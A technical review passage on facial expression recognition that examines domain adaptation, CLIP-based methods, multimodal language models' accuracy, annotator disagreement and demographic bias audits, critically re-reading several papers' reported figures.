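Developers of an app that anyone can download have to rely on generalisation, because they don't know in advance whose faces it will analyse or which cameras people will use. The maker of a driver monitor can film volunteers in the driver's seat with the production camera and adapt the network to those recordings without labelling them. The maker has to do this again for each new camera or market.

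A third option, test-time adaptation, adjusts the network to unlabelled faces during use, so it needs no target images beforehand. But the network keeps changing after its last test, and without labels nobody can tell whether its accuracy has risen or fallen.

### Adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment is a form of domain adaptation. A second network, the domain classifier, tries to guess which dataset a face came from, and the feature network learns to defeat it. One training step works as follows:

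1. Compute features for a batch of labelled source faces and a batch of unlabelled target faces.
2. Calculate the expression loss $L_{\text{expr}}$ on the source faces, the only ones with labels.
3. Have the domain classifier $D$ estimate, for every face, the probability that it came from the source.
4. Update $D$ to guess better.
5. Update the feature network to recognise expressions better and to make $D$ guess worse.

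For source features $f_i^s$ and target features $f_j^t$, the domain classifier's loss is

$$L_{\text{dom}}=-\frac1{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\ln D(f_i^s)-\frac1{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\ln\big(1-D(f_j^t)\big)$$

The domain classifier minimises $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the feature network minimises $L_{\text{expr}}-\lambda L_{\text{dom}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alignment. If the best $D$ can do is output 0.5 for every face, $L_{\text{dom}}$ is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39, and $D$ can no longer identify the dataset from the features. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks combines both updates by leaving the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplying the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass.

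In *Graph-Attention Network with Adversarial Domain Alignment for Robust Cross-Domain Facial Expression Recognition*, Ghaedi, BabaAhmadi and colleagues (December 2025) added two further losses and a graph-attention layer to this method and called the result GAT-ADA. One loss matches how the features vary together in source and target (CORAL), and the other matches their averages after a kernel transformation (MMD). The graph-attention layer arranges the faces of a batch in a ring and mixes each face's features with those of its two neighbours. Because the batches are shuffled, the neighbours are random faces, and it is hard to see how they could help identify the expression of the face between them.

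RAF-DB was the labelled source, and five other datasets were unlabelled targets. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Ghaedi and colleagues list for methods built on ResNet-50. FTDNN is an ordinary fine-tuned network, and CADA is a general-purpose adversarial method. The last column averages the four targets other than FER2013.

| Method | CK+ | JAFFE | SFEW | FER2013 | ExpW | Mean without FER2013 |
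|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTDNN (2017) | 79.1 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 56.0 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| CADA (2018) | 72.1 | 52.1 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| AGRA (2022) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| AGLRLS (2024) | 87.6 | 62.0 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| FER-DAS (2025) | 89.3 | 69.9 | 57.4 | 61.8 | – | – |
| GAT-ADA (2025) | 88.0 | 54.1 | 58.1 | 98.0 | 73.7 | 68.5 |

Ghaedi and colleagues report a mean of 74.4% over all five targets, 4.8 points above FER-DAS. The lead comes from their 98.0% on FER2013, which is not credible. The highest reported accuracy for networks trained on FER2013's own labels is about 82%. Many of those labels are wrong, and a network that has never seen them cannot reproduce the mistakes. The target labels probably influenced the training, or something went wrong in the evaluation. The paper also lists an AUC of 0.9992 on JAFFE, which would mean almost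 perfect ranking, alongside an accuracy of 54%.

Without FER2013, GAT-ADA falls below AGLRLS. The 4.8-point lead is also a difference between averages over different targets, because FER-DAS has no ExpW result. FER-DAS is ahead by an average of more than five points on CK+, JAFFE and SFEW.

The ablation has the same problem. Removing gradient reversal lowered GAT-ADA's accuracy on FER2013 from 98.0% to 64.5%. Ghaedi and colleagues take this difference as proof that alignment is crucial, but it is not evidence for that if the 98.0% is wrong.

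The older results are more modest and more believable. AGRA and AGLRLS, which align features from separate face regions as well as the whole face, beat the ordinary fine-tuned network by six to nine points. CADA did slightly worse than that network on average, so adversarial training alone does not guarantee a gain.

### When alignment does harm

Alignment compares the features of two whole collections of faces without using their labels. If the collections contain different proportions of each expression, making the features match forces some faces into the wrong class.

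About 61% of the RAF-DB test faces are happy or neutral. In AffectNet's seven-class validation set the share is two sevenths, or 29%. Suppose a network classifies every RAF-DB face correctly, and someone aligns its features perfectly with unlabelled faces that have AffectNet's even mixture. Then 61% of the target faces must also land where the classifier answers "happy" or "neutral". Only 29% belong there, so at least 32% of the target faces get a wrong label, however good the network is. In general, if $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the error rates on source and target, and $\pi_k^s$ and $\pi_k^t$ the shares of expression $k$, perfect alignment implies

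$$e_s+e_t\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_k\big|\pi_k^s-\pi_k^t\big|$$

In practice, alignment is imperfect, so the effect is smaller. Giving more weight to source classes that are common in the target should also help, but without target labels the weights must be estimated. Li and Deng's ECAN reweights classes this way and reached 47.4% on ExpW in the same comparison, 20 points below the ordinary fine-tuned network.

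A test-time method shows the harm more directly. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, trained a large Transformer on RAF-DB, FER+ or a reduced AffectNet, and then let eight methods adjust it to the test faces in batches of 16. One of them, SHOT, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)]-H(\mathbb{E}[p]),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

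together with a loss on its own provisional labels. The first term rewards confident predictions. The second rewards an even spread of predictions over the expressions, although a typical batch from RAF-DB has about six happy faces out of 16.

On AffectNet, whose test classes are equal in size, SHOT raised the accuracy of the network trained on RAF-DB from 49.5% to 56.5% and that of the network trained on FER+ from 41.8% to 53.2%. On RAF-DB, it lowered the accuracy of the RAF-DB network from 92.9% to 69.7%. Turnbull and colleagues attribute the gains to AffectNet's noisy labels. Class frequencies are a better explanation, because label noise does not account for the 23-point loss when the network was trained on RAF-DB, whose labels are fairly clean.

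The gentler methods changed accuracy less, in either direction. T3A, which shifts the reference point for each expression towards confidently classified target faces, raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over the six transfers from one dataset to another. TENT, which only makes predictions more confident, raised it by 0.2, and SHOT lowered it by 2.0. T3A barely slowed the network down, while SHOT made it almost four times slower. Turnbull and colleagues recommend choosing a method by how noisy the target dataset is and how much it differs from the source, but label noise can't be measured when the target has no labels.

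### CAFE and the question of CLIP

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Generalizable Facial Expression Recognition* (2024) that a developer may be unable to get even unlabelled target images. Their method, CAFE, uses a single training dataset and starts from CLIP, a model already trained on a huge collection of captioned web images.

CLIP's image encoder turns a face into 512 numbers, $F$, and stays fixed throughout. A ResNet-18 looks at the same face and produces 512 further numbers, $M$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes to between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two element by element gives the features for classification:

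$$\tilde F=\sigma(M)\odot F$$

A mask value of 0.9 keeps most of a CLIP feature, and 0.1 nearly removes it. The trainable network can therefore weaken features but can't amplify them, reverse their sign or create new ones, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of one dataset. During training, two extra losses divide the 512 channels among the seven expressions, 73 or 74 each, and push the strongest channel in each group to stand out.

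The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on RAF-DB. MMA contains about 128,000 images, mostly of people of European and American descent.

| Classifier | FER+ | AffectNet | SFEW | MMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four earlier methods | 58.4 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 37.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 58.1 | 43.3 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-18 joined to CLIP features | 59.7 | 44.3 | 41.3 | 44.6 |
| CAFE without the sigmoid | 62.6 | 46.4 | 46.6 | 45.5 |
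| CAFE with ResNet-18 | 73.2 | 45.9 | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.1 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CAFE with ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 47.5 | 51.1 | 57.5 |

CAFE beat the best earlier method by almost 15 percentage points on FER+ but by only two on AffectNet. Its accuracy on RAF-DB itself was 88.7%, slightly below the 89.5% of the best competing method.

Access to CLIP's pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Concatenating CLIP's features with those of a ResNet-18, with a similar number of trainable weights, gave 59.7% on FER+, hardly more than the ResNet-18 alone. The mask added 13 points to that. Yuhang Zhang and colleagues conclude that their design makes CLIP's features generalise. But a classifier trained on the concatenated features can rely on the ResNet and largely ignore CLIP, so this comparison doesn't measure what CLIP's features could do by themselves. The paper doesn't test a linear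 classifier on the fixed CLIP features alone or the same mask on features from a network with different pretraining, either of which would measure this.

The last two rows matter more for choosing a system because they show that a better backbone could provide much of CAFE's gain over its rivals. A ResNet-50 without CLIP or a mask scored 70.1% on FER+, 12 points above every earlier method in the comparison. Adding CAFE raised accuracy by five points on FER+ and almost nine on MMA, but did not raise it on AffectNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on RAF-DB (88.4% and 88.5%), so a within-dataset test would not have revealed the 12-point difference between them on FER+. Turnbull and colleagues' Transformer, pretrained on faces and then trained on RAF-DB, reached 74.5% on FER+ and 49.5% on AffectNet before any adaptation.

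*Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) lists a method that reaches 51.9% on AffectNet after training on RAF-DB's 12,271 labelled faces. A model that learned from written descriptions of faces, without training on RAF-DB's labels, also reaches 51.9%.

### More datasets, and a backbone trained on people

The simplest way to try to make a classifier generalise is to train it on several datasets at once. The network is then less likely to rely on a detail that goes with an expression in only one of them. In the twelve-dataset study by Suresh and colleagues, training on the eleven other datasets beat training on the best single one for eight of the twelve test sets, but the average gain over all twelve was only 1.6 points.

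Turnbull and colleagues got a less encouraging result with pairs:

| Test set | Trained on each of the other two alone | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| FER+ | 58.8 (AffectNet), 74.5 (RAF-DB) | 70.6 |
| AffectNet | 49.5 (RAF-DB), 41.8 (FER+) | 46.8 |
| RAF-DB | 81.0 (FER+), 72.2 (AffectNet) | 77.0 |

Pooling the two sources never beat using the better one alone, but it always beat the average of the two used separately. A developer without labelled target faces can't know which source is better, so pooling is still the safer choice.

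One network can also learn from datasets with different kinds of labels. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) trained jointly on two datasets, one labeled with action units and the other with expressions. This improved results on unseen datasets of both kinds, although the drop remained large for expressions.

*MotivNet* (December 2025) uses a much larger backbone, Meta's Sapiens model, which was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 300 million images of people. The version used here was then trained to locate 308 points on the body, 274 of them on the face. Rahul Medicharla and Alper Yilmaz fine-tuned it on AffectNet alone, using 3,803 faces for each of seven expressions so that no class dominated.

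MotivNet reached 58.6% on JAFFE, 80.0% on CK+ and 53.9% on FER2013. AGRA scored three to five points higher on each, though Medicharla and Yilmaz call MotivNet's results competitive with cross-domain methods. MotivNet's task was harder because AGRA used unlabelled images from the target datasets and MotivNet used none. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary ResNet-50 that Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned on AffectNet, which also used no target images. It reached 57.7% on FER2013, beating MotivNet even though MotivNet's billion-parameter backbone is far larger. The balanced sample may explain this, because it left MotivNet with 26,621 images, less than a tenth of AffectNet's labelled faces.

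### Multimodal language models without expression training

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. Its training images are much more varied than those in any expression dataset, so it might not depend on patterns peculiar to one dataset.

The widest test of this is FERBench, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave 20 models 11,072 test images from RAF-DB, FER+, AffectNet and SFEW. They told each model it was an expert, asked "which expression is most prominent in this image?" and listed the possible labels.

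*An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy* (Castrillón-Santana, Freire-Obregón and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompts on seven smaller open models. One prompt listed the seven labels, and the other three were open-ended, asking for the person's facial expression "in a single word". The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of these models and of specialised classifiers. AffectNet results are for seven classes unless marked.

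| Model | Training or prompt | RAF-DB | FER+ | AffectNet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | Trained on the same dataset | 92 | – | 67 | Jamróz and colleagues |
| POSTER++ | Trained on another web dataset | 75–77 | – | 42–49 | Jamróz and colleagues |
| Large Transformer | Trained on one of the other two datasets | 72–81 | 59–75 | 42–49 | Turnbull and colleagues |
| PaliGemma 3B (448 pixels) | Labels listed | 77 | 63 | 48 | Castrillón-Santana and colleagues |
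| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Open question | 73 | 68 | 41 | Castrillón-Santana and colleagues |
| InternVL3-38B | Labels listed | 79 | 66 | 44 (8 classes) | Fan Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Labels listed | 73 | 68 | 48 (8 classes) | Fan Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Labels listed | 23 | 35 | 13 (8 classes) | Fan Zhang and colleagues |

Except for GPT-5, the general models do about as well as specialised classifiers that were trained on other datasets, but far worse than classifiers trained on the dataset being tested. They are weakest on rare expressions. In FERBench, most reached an F1 above 70% for happiness, while the best score for contempt was 20%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

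The GPT-5 figures can't fairly measure what the model can recognise. Neutral faces make up 22% of the RAF-DB test set and an eighth of AffectNet's, so a system would score GPT-5's 23% and 13% by answering "neutral" almost every time. GPT-4o did the same. Fan Zhang and colleagues blame blurry images, but many RAF-DB photographs are sharp, and the 2025 paper on face captions lists 75.8% on RAF-DB for the older GPT-4V. Refusals counted as "neutral", or a fault in sending the images, would explain the result better.

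The wording of the prompt changes the results a great deal. Averaged over the three datasets, the large Florence-2 model scored 24% when the prompt listed the labels and 55% with an open question, while PaliGemma scored 63% with the labels listed and 49% or less with open questions. The table uses the prompts that scored best on the test images, which slightly inflates the results. To turn free answers to the open questions into labels, Castrillón-Santana and colleagues used a list of synonyms drawn up with ChatGPT, in which "annoyed" counts as neutral.

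Their comparison with a specialised network is less useful, because something probably went wrong when they ran it. They report 15% accuracy on RAF-DB for ResEmoteNet trained on AffectNet, which is close to chance, whereas other networks trained on AffectNet reach 56% to 80% there.

How researchers read a model's answer can matter as much as the question they ask. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychologists had rated for 40 emotions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On the five emotions the psychologists agreed on most, kappa between two psychologists was 0.468. The models averaged 0.425 when they wrote out a list of ratings, and 0.553 when the researchers asked one yes/no question per emotion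 and used the probability of "yes".

The models had not changed, so the earlier conclusion that such models barely beat guessing was largely due to the method. The gain was smaller on real faces. On 2,052 photographs of posed expressions, the same switch raised accuracy by three points on average and lowered it for two of the eleven models.

Fine-tuning a general model on expression labels closes much of the remaining gap. Fan Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 359,189 pooled images, which raised its accuracy from 62.7% to 88.7% on RAF-DB and from 35.7% to 48.5% on AffectNet. The pool probably includes the training sets of both datasets, so these figures don't measure transfer. *FEALLM* (2025) reports that instruction tuning on facial analysis instead lowered the accuracy of another model, LLaVA-1.5, on AffectNet.

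The scores without task training may not measure pure transfer either. RAF-DB, FER+ and AffectNet all came from the web, as did much of these models' training data. FERBench uses only test images to prevent leakage, which keeps them out of the researchers' own fine-tuning. The images could still have been in the earlier training data of Gemini or InternVL, and the paper reports no check for overlap.

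Having seen a test photograph during training helps a model little, but having seen it beside the word "angry" may help more, and the collectors of FER2013 and AffectNet found their images by searching for such words. Scores of 40% to 50% on AffectNet rule out wholesale memorisation but not a smaller benefit. The same doubt applies to CLIP, and therefore to CAFE. Testing on photographs of newly recruited volunteers would remove this doubt.

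### When annotators disagree

Alignment can't help when two datasets were labelled by different rules. For example, faint smiles might count as neutral in the source and happy in the target. If a tenth of the target faces are such smiles, perfect alignment groups them with the source's faint smiles, so the classifier labels them neutral and its accuracy on the target cannot exceed 90%. Training on labelled target faces would teach the network the target's rule and raise its score, but would not establish which annotators were right.

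Annotators can also disagree within a single dataset. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of multimodal models on DFEW, a set of film clips each labeled by ten annotators. Without training on the task, Qwen3-VL-8B matched the majority label on 58.1% of 11,697 clips. On clips where annotators had disagreed, 61.7% of the model's errors matched a label chosen by at least one annotator. Some of these matches would occur anyway because the model often confuses certain emotions, so the researchers shuffled its wrong answers among clips with the same majority label and the same number of majority votes. The match rate fell to 43.1%, which means the model was often responding to the same ambiguity in a particular clip as the dissenting annotators.

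Fine-tuning on DFEW raised accuracy to 75.4%. Another 15.7% of the answers matched a label chosen by a minority of annotators, and the remaining 8.9% matched no annotator's label or were missing. Ordinary accuracy counts both groups as equally wrong.

Training on the annotators' votes instead of a single label keeps some information about their disagreement. *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (2025) used this approach on DFEW and improved accuracy on a second video dataset. A network trained this way can output 60% neutral and 40% sad for a clip. If an application needs a single label, someone still has to decide whether to call that clip neutral, which four of the ten annotators would dispute.

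## Unequal errors across age, gender, race and culture

The scores discussed so far are averages over everyone in the test images, so they can hide a group whose expressions the classifier often misclassifies. To look for such a group, researchers need a demographic label for every face and a definition of equal treatment.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

Let $Y$ be the correct expression, $\hat Y$ the predicted one and $A$ the group a person belongs to. Three common definitions require the following quantities to be the same for every group $a$:

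$$\text{accuracy: } P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=a)$$

$$\text{recall: } P(\hat Y=k\mid Y=k,\,A=a)\ \text{ for each expression } k$$

$$\text{label rate: } P(\hat Y=k\mid A=a)\ \text{ for each expression } k$$

The fairness literature calls equal recall "equal opportunity" and equal label rates "demographic parity".

Suppose a test set contains 100 women, 80 happy and 20 angry, and 100 men, 50 happy and 50 angry. The table gives percentages for three imaginary classifiers, with the figure for women first.

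| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall, happy | Recall, angry | Share labelled angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 / 80 | 95 / 80 | 20 / 80 | 8 / 50 |
| B | 84 / 75 | 90 / 90 | 60 / 60 | 20 / 35 |
| C | 85 / 85 | 81 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 35 / 35 |

Classifier A is equally accurate for women and men but misses four out of five angry women. Classifier B has equal recall for both groups but is less accurate for men, because more men are angry and B recognises anger less reliably than happiness. Classifier C labels 35% of each group angry by mislabelling 15 happy women as angry and 15 angry men as happy.

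If 20% of the women and 50% of the men in a dataset look angry, a perfect classifier will label them at those rates and fail a test that requires equal label rates. That test makes sense only if the groups show each expression equally often, as in a lab dataset where everyone poses every expression.

### Rare groups and stereotyped groups

A training set has representational bias if some groups are rare in it, and stereotypical bias if a group's share varies from one expression to another. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) finds both in AffectNet, using gender and race estimated from the faces by a network called FairFace. White people make up 68% of the training images and Southeast Asian people 1.4%. Women make up 51% of the faces overall, but 60% of the happy ones and 28% of the angry ones.

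Gender and expression are also linked in images not collected for FER. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a huge collection of captioned web images and found that men were overrepresented among angry and disgusted faces and women among happy ones. Links between expression and race were weaker and depended on which program had labelled race.

To measure how each fault affects a classifier, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues created it on purpose. They first cut AffectNet down until every group had the same number of images for each expression. From this balanced pool they drew training sets of constant size in three ways:

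- They varied one group's share of the whole set (women for gender, white people for race).
- They varied that group's share of the happy faces only.
- They varied its share of the angry faces in one direction and of the sad faces in the other.

The researchers applied each bias at eleven strengths, for gender and for race, which gave 66 training set designs. They trained a ResNet-50 three times on each design and tested all 198 networks on AffectNet's ordinary test images. They compared how often the networks gave each label to each group, as though every group showed each expression equally often, so a perfect classifier would count as unbiased on this measure.

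Changing women's share of the whole training set from 20% to 80% hardly changed the difference in label rates. Linking gender to anger and sadness had a much larger effect, which grew fairly steadily with the strength of the link. When only happiness was linked to gender, the effect stayed small until the link was nearly complete and then rose sharply. Stereotyped training sets also raised the networks' error rates, by up to 5% when the set contained no happy women, or no angry women and no sad men.

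Across all the experiments, differences in label rates had a rank correlation of 0.70 with Cramér's V, a measure of how closely group and expression are linked in the training data. No measure of representational bias, meaning unequal group sizes, had an absolute correlation above 0.15 with any measure of unfairness. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because two thirds of the experiments barely changed the overall group sizes. In the experiments that did, a measure of representational bias had a correlation of 0.83 with differences in recall. Unequal group sizes therefore also carry over into predictions, although less strongly than links between group and expression.

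The evidence is weaker for race. The test set has 3,488 images, and if 7% of them show Black people, as in the training set, there are only about 36 Black faces per expression. Recall measured on 36 faces has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. Because the reported gap is the largest difference between any two groups, chance alone would produce sizeable gaps even for a fair network.

### Bias from annotators

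A dataset can also link women to "happy" because annotators judge the same smile differently on a woman and on a man. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) looked for this by comparing faces with the same muscle movements. OpenFace, a free toolkit, detected raised cheeks (action unit 6) and raised lip corners (action unit 12). The table shows the percentage of faces with both movements that were labelled "happy". CFD, the Chicago Face Database, consists of posed studio portraits.

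| Dataset | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| KDEF (lab) | 83.8 | 77.1 |
| CFD (lab) | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand (web) | 77.8 | 86.0 |

In the web datasets, men were more likely than women to be labelled "angry" after the same kind of adjustment. Chen and Joo also found that younger people were more often labelled "happy". They found no consistent difference by race, though most of the faces were young and white.

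They credit the lab datasets' better result to careful vetting by experts. A simpler explanation is that lab labels usually record the expression people were asked to pose, so no annotator had to judge the face. The lab samples are also too small to rule out a difference between men and women. For example, among CFD faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 38% of men and 49% of women were labelled "happy", a gap that was not statistically significant.

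The gaps in the web datasets probably overstate the annotators' bias. Chen and Joo checked that OpenFace was about equally accurate for both genders and concluded that its errors could not cause a gap. They can, if women in the dataset really smile more often. Suppose 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling, and the detector finds 85% of smiles and raises a false alarm on 10% of other faces, regardless of gender. The share of detected smiles that are real is then

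$$\frac{0.6\times0.85}{0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.10}=93\%\ \text{for women},\qquad \frac{0.4\times0.85}{0.4\times0.85+0.6\times0.10}=85\%\ \text{for men}.$$

Unbiased annotators would then produce a gap of eight points, about what Chen and Joo found. Some annotator bias is still likely, because psychologists have found that observers rate women's faces as happier than men's when the smiles are equally intense.

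A network trained on such labels predicts happiness at different rates for women and men. Chen and Joo trained a ResNet-50 on ExpW and tested it on CFD portraits, in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. After they changed enough training labels to remove the gap, the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%. At the same time, they balanced the training images by gender and muscle movement, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement.

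### Seven models and four datasets

*Faces of Fairness* compared seven models trained on the combined AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB datasets. The table gives the largest gap in recall for any single expression, in percentage points. The last column gives the paper's overall bias score, which is the average of the largest gaps across four fairness measures and across age, gender and race. ViT is a general-purpose Transformer, and POSTER and CEPrompt were designed for FER.

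| Model | Age | Gender | Race | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 14.6 |
| XceptionNet | 8.5 | 10.9 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| CEPrompt | 7.9 | 11.6 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| POSTER | 5.6 | 11.6 | 25.0 | 15.5 |
| MobileNet | 8.3 | 11.8 | 20.5 | 15.6 |
| CLIP | 9.4 | 15.4 | 27.3 | 16.7 |
| ViT | 5.8 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 19.0 |

Mohammad Mehdi Hosseini and his co-authors conclude that residual networks such as ResNet and XceptionNet are the least biased and Transformers the most. The differences between models are modest compared with the gaps between groups that every model shows. ViT ranks as the most biased only when the score includes the ratio of missed faces to false alarms, one of four measures, which is unstable when either number is small. Without it, the scores are 12.8 for CLIP, 12.0 for ViT and 10.7 for both ResNet and XceptionNet. The models were also trained differently.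 ViT, MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet had 30 epochs of full training, while the other three had only five epochs of fine-tuning.

Equal label rates are a poor target on these images. Of the people shown, 53% of the women and 35% of the men are labeled happy, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 18 points. The seven models had gaps of 14 to 16 points for "happy", which the bias score counts as bias.

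For the datasets, the paper reports bias scores of 30.4% for AffectNet, 30.1% for RAF-DB, 29.5% for ExpW and 27.9% for FER2013. This ranking deserves little weight. The scores are close together, and at least one of the seven measures behind them appears to be wrong. That measure, the Conditional-Entropy Bias Index, asks how much knowing someone's group reduces the uncertainty $H$ about the expression:

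$$\frac1k\sum_{a}\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{H(Y\mid a)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups. The paper gives 62.5% for gender in AffectNet. Applied to the counts in *Biased Heritage*, the formula gives about 5%. Happy is the most common label for both women and men, so knowing the gender helps little in guessing the expression.

In a separate experiment, Hosseini and his co-authors trained a network on three of the datasets and tested it on the fourth. They interpreted the results as showing more bias in RAF-DB and FER2013 than in AffectNet and ExpW, although AffectNet had the highest bias score in the first ranking and FER2013 the lowest. The test mainly measures domain shift and how hard each dataset is, so it provides little evidence about fairness between groups.

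### Who assigned the age, gender and race

Most photographs from the web lack demographic information, so *Faces of Fairness* estimated age, gender and race from the face with DeepFace, a free program. Hosseini and his co-authors argue that the program's errors affect all groups equally, so using it throughout keeps comparisons valid.

The two estimators disagree even on gender. DeepFace labels 62% of the faces in the four combined datasets as men. AffectNet supplies two thirds of those faces, and FairFace labels 49% of AffectNet's faces as men. Both figures could be right only if about 88% of the faces in the other three datasets were men, which is implausible.

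Race estimates are much less accurate for some groups than for others. *FairFace* (2019), which introduced the network of the same name, reports accuracy of 93% for white faces, 61% for Indian, 38% for Southeast Asian and 25% for Latino, averaged over three outside collections. Estimates are better on studio portraits with broader categories. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that the network identified gender correctly for 97% of faces, and race for about 90% when it used four racial groups.

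Random errors in assigning people to groups make real gaps look smaller by mixing the groups, but errors related to facial expression can create a false gap. For example, a gender estimator that is more likely to label a smiling face as a woman's will produce a link between women and "happy" in any dataset. RAF-DB is less prone to this problem because it comes with its own gender, age and race annotations, and Chen and Joo still found a ten-point gap there.

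DeepFace classified only 0.3% of the faces as under 16 and 1.0% as over 54. The small age gaps in the table therefore mostly reflect differences between young and middle-aged adults and give little information about children or older people.

### Audits of commercial and open systems

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), an early audit of commercial products, Lauren Rhue ran Face++ and Microsoft's service on portraits of professional basketball players. Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores than white players with the same degree of smile. Microsoft's service gave Black players higher contempt scores when the expression was ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as smiles widened. The portraits had no correct emotion labels to check the scores against, so the audit could not establish which group the products had misread.

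Eugenia Kim and three colleagues compared the accuracy of four commercial systems across age groups in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021). In both 2019 and 2020, all four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older adults. Accuracy differed little between men and women. Age-related folds around the mouth and eyes can resemble an expression, so older faces may be harder to read. Human scores on the same photographs would help show whether the errors come from the software or from the difficulty of the task.

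Face detection fails for some people before any expression is classified, and an accuracy calculated only on detected faces leaves out these failures. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial face detectors on degraded photographs. Errors were roughly 25% more likely for the two oldest age groups than for the two youngest, and 25% more likely for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Dim lighting raised the chance of an error by 60%.

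The most detailed recent audit is *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, published in October 2026 by Tobias Hallmen, Robin-Nico Kampa and Elisabeth André. They tested five freely available models, all trained on AffectNet, on photographs of children. On CAFE, a set of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, the models scored between 49% and 64%. On average, they labelled 56% of the fearful children as surprised and 38% as fearful.

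The figures from Hallmen and his co-authors do not establish the "child gap" they describe. The five models averaged 59% on the children's faces in CAFE and 58% on the mostly adult faces in AffectNet's validation set, although the two tests differ in their classes and images. Untrained adults average 66% on CAFE, so the photographs are also hard for people. Nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from age without adult photographs taken in the same way.

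Comparisons within CAFE are more informative. Accuracy was 69% with the mouth closed and 46% with it open, because the models tended to classify a dropped jaw as surprise. After adjustment for the different mix of expressions, the gap was still 10 to 21 points, depending on the model. Accuracy was 61% for white children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children. Only ten South Asian children took part, however, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

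They conclude that skin tone does not explain the errors, but they used race labels and did not measure skin tone, so the conclusion holds at most for these photographs. The face-detection audit found more errors on darker skin in degraded images, and a carefully lit portrait avoids many of the conditions that cause those errors.

### What handcrafted features change

Handcrafted geometry may not avoid racial bias, even though a landmark angle contains no skin colour. The angle is only as accurate as the landmark detector, which was trained on its own set of faces.

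Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven detectors on 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia. They counted a detection as successful if the average landmark error was below 5% of the face's diagonal. On frontal photographs, the average success rate across the detectors was 80% for people without dementia and 64% for people with it. For the mouth alone, the rates were 92% and 83%. Retraining four of the detectors on these participants improved results for both groups but left a large gap between them.

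The study compares two groups of older people, so it does not measure the effect of age. Its error threshold, 5% of the diagonal, is also loose for a classifier built on angles. In a square face crop 100 pixels wide, that is seven pixels, more than twice the error that distorted the mouth angle in the earlier example, so many faces the study counts as successes would still give misleading angles.

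Facial palsy, a paralysis of one side of the face, makes facial landmarks harder to locate. *Using Eye Aspect Ratio to Enhance Fast and Objective Assessment* describes a detector that was trained on patients but still misplaced the eye region in 17.1% of cases. *Role for 2D image generated 3D face models in the rehabilitation* reports that large errors remain at the mouth when its two sides don't move together.

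The other problem is that a classifier trained on symmetrical smiles has had few examples of the angles produced when a patient smiles and only one mouth corner rises. Perfect landmarks would not fix this. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* cites a study by Xu and colleagues of 45 patients, in which expression accuracy was 23.9% before training on images of palsy and 66.6% afterwards. After that training, accuracy was 72% for mild paralysis and 62% for severe.

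Geometry can also be an advantage with these patients. *AI-Based Angle Map Analysis of Facial Asymmetry in Peripheral Facial Palsy* compares 91 pairs of landmarks on the left and right of the face and finds that their angles correlate moderately to strongly with doctors' ratings of severity. A classifier still needs examples of asymmetrical faces to learn what the angles mean.

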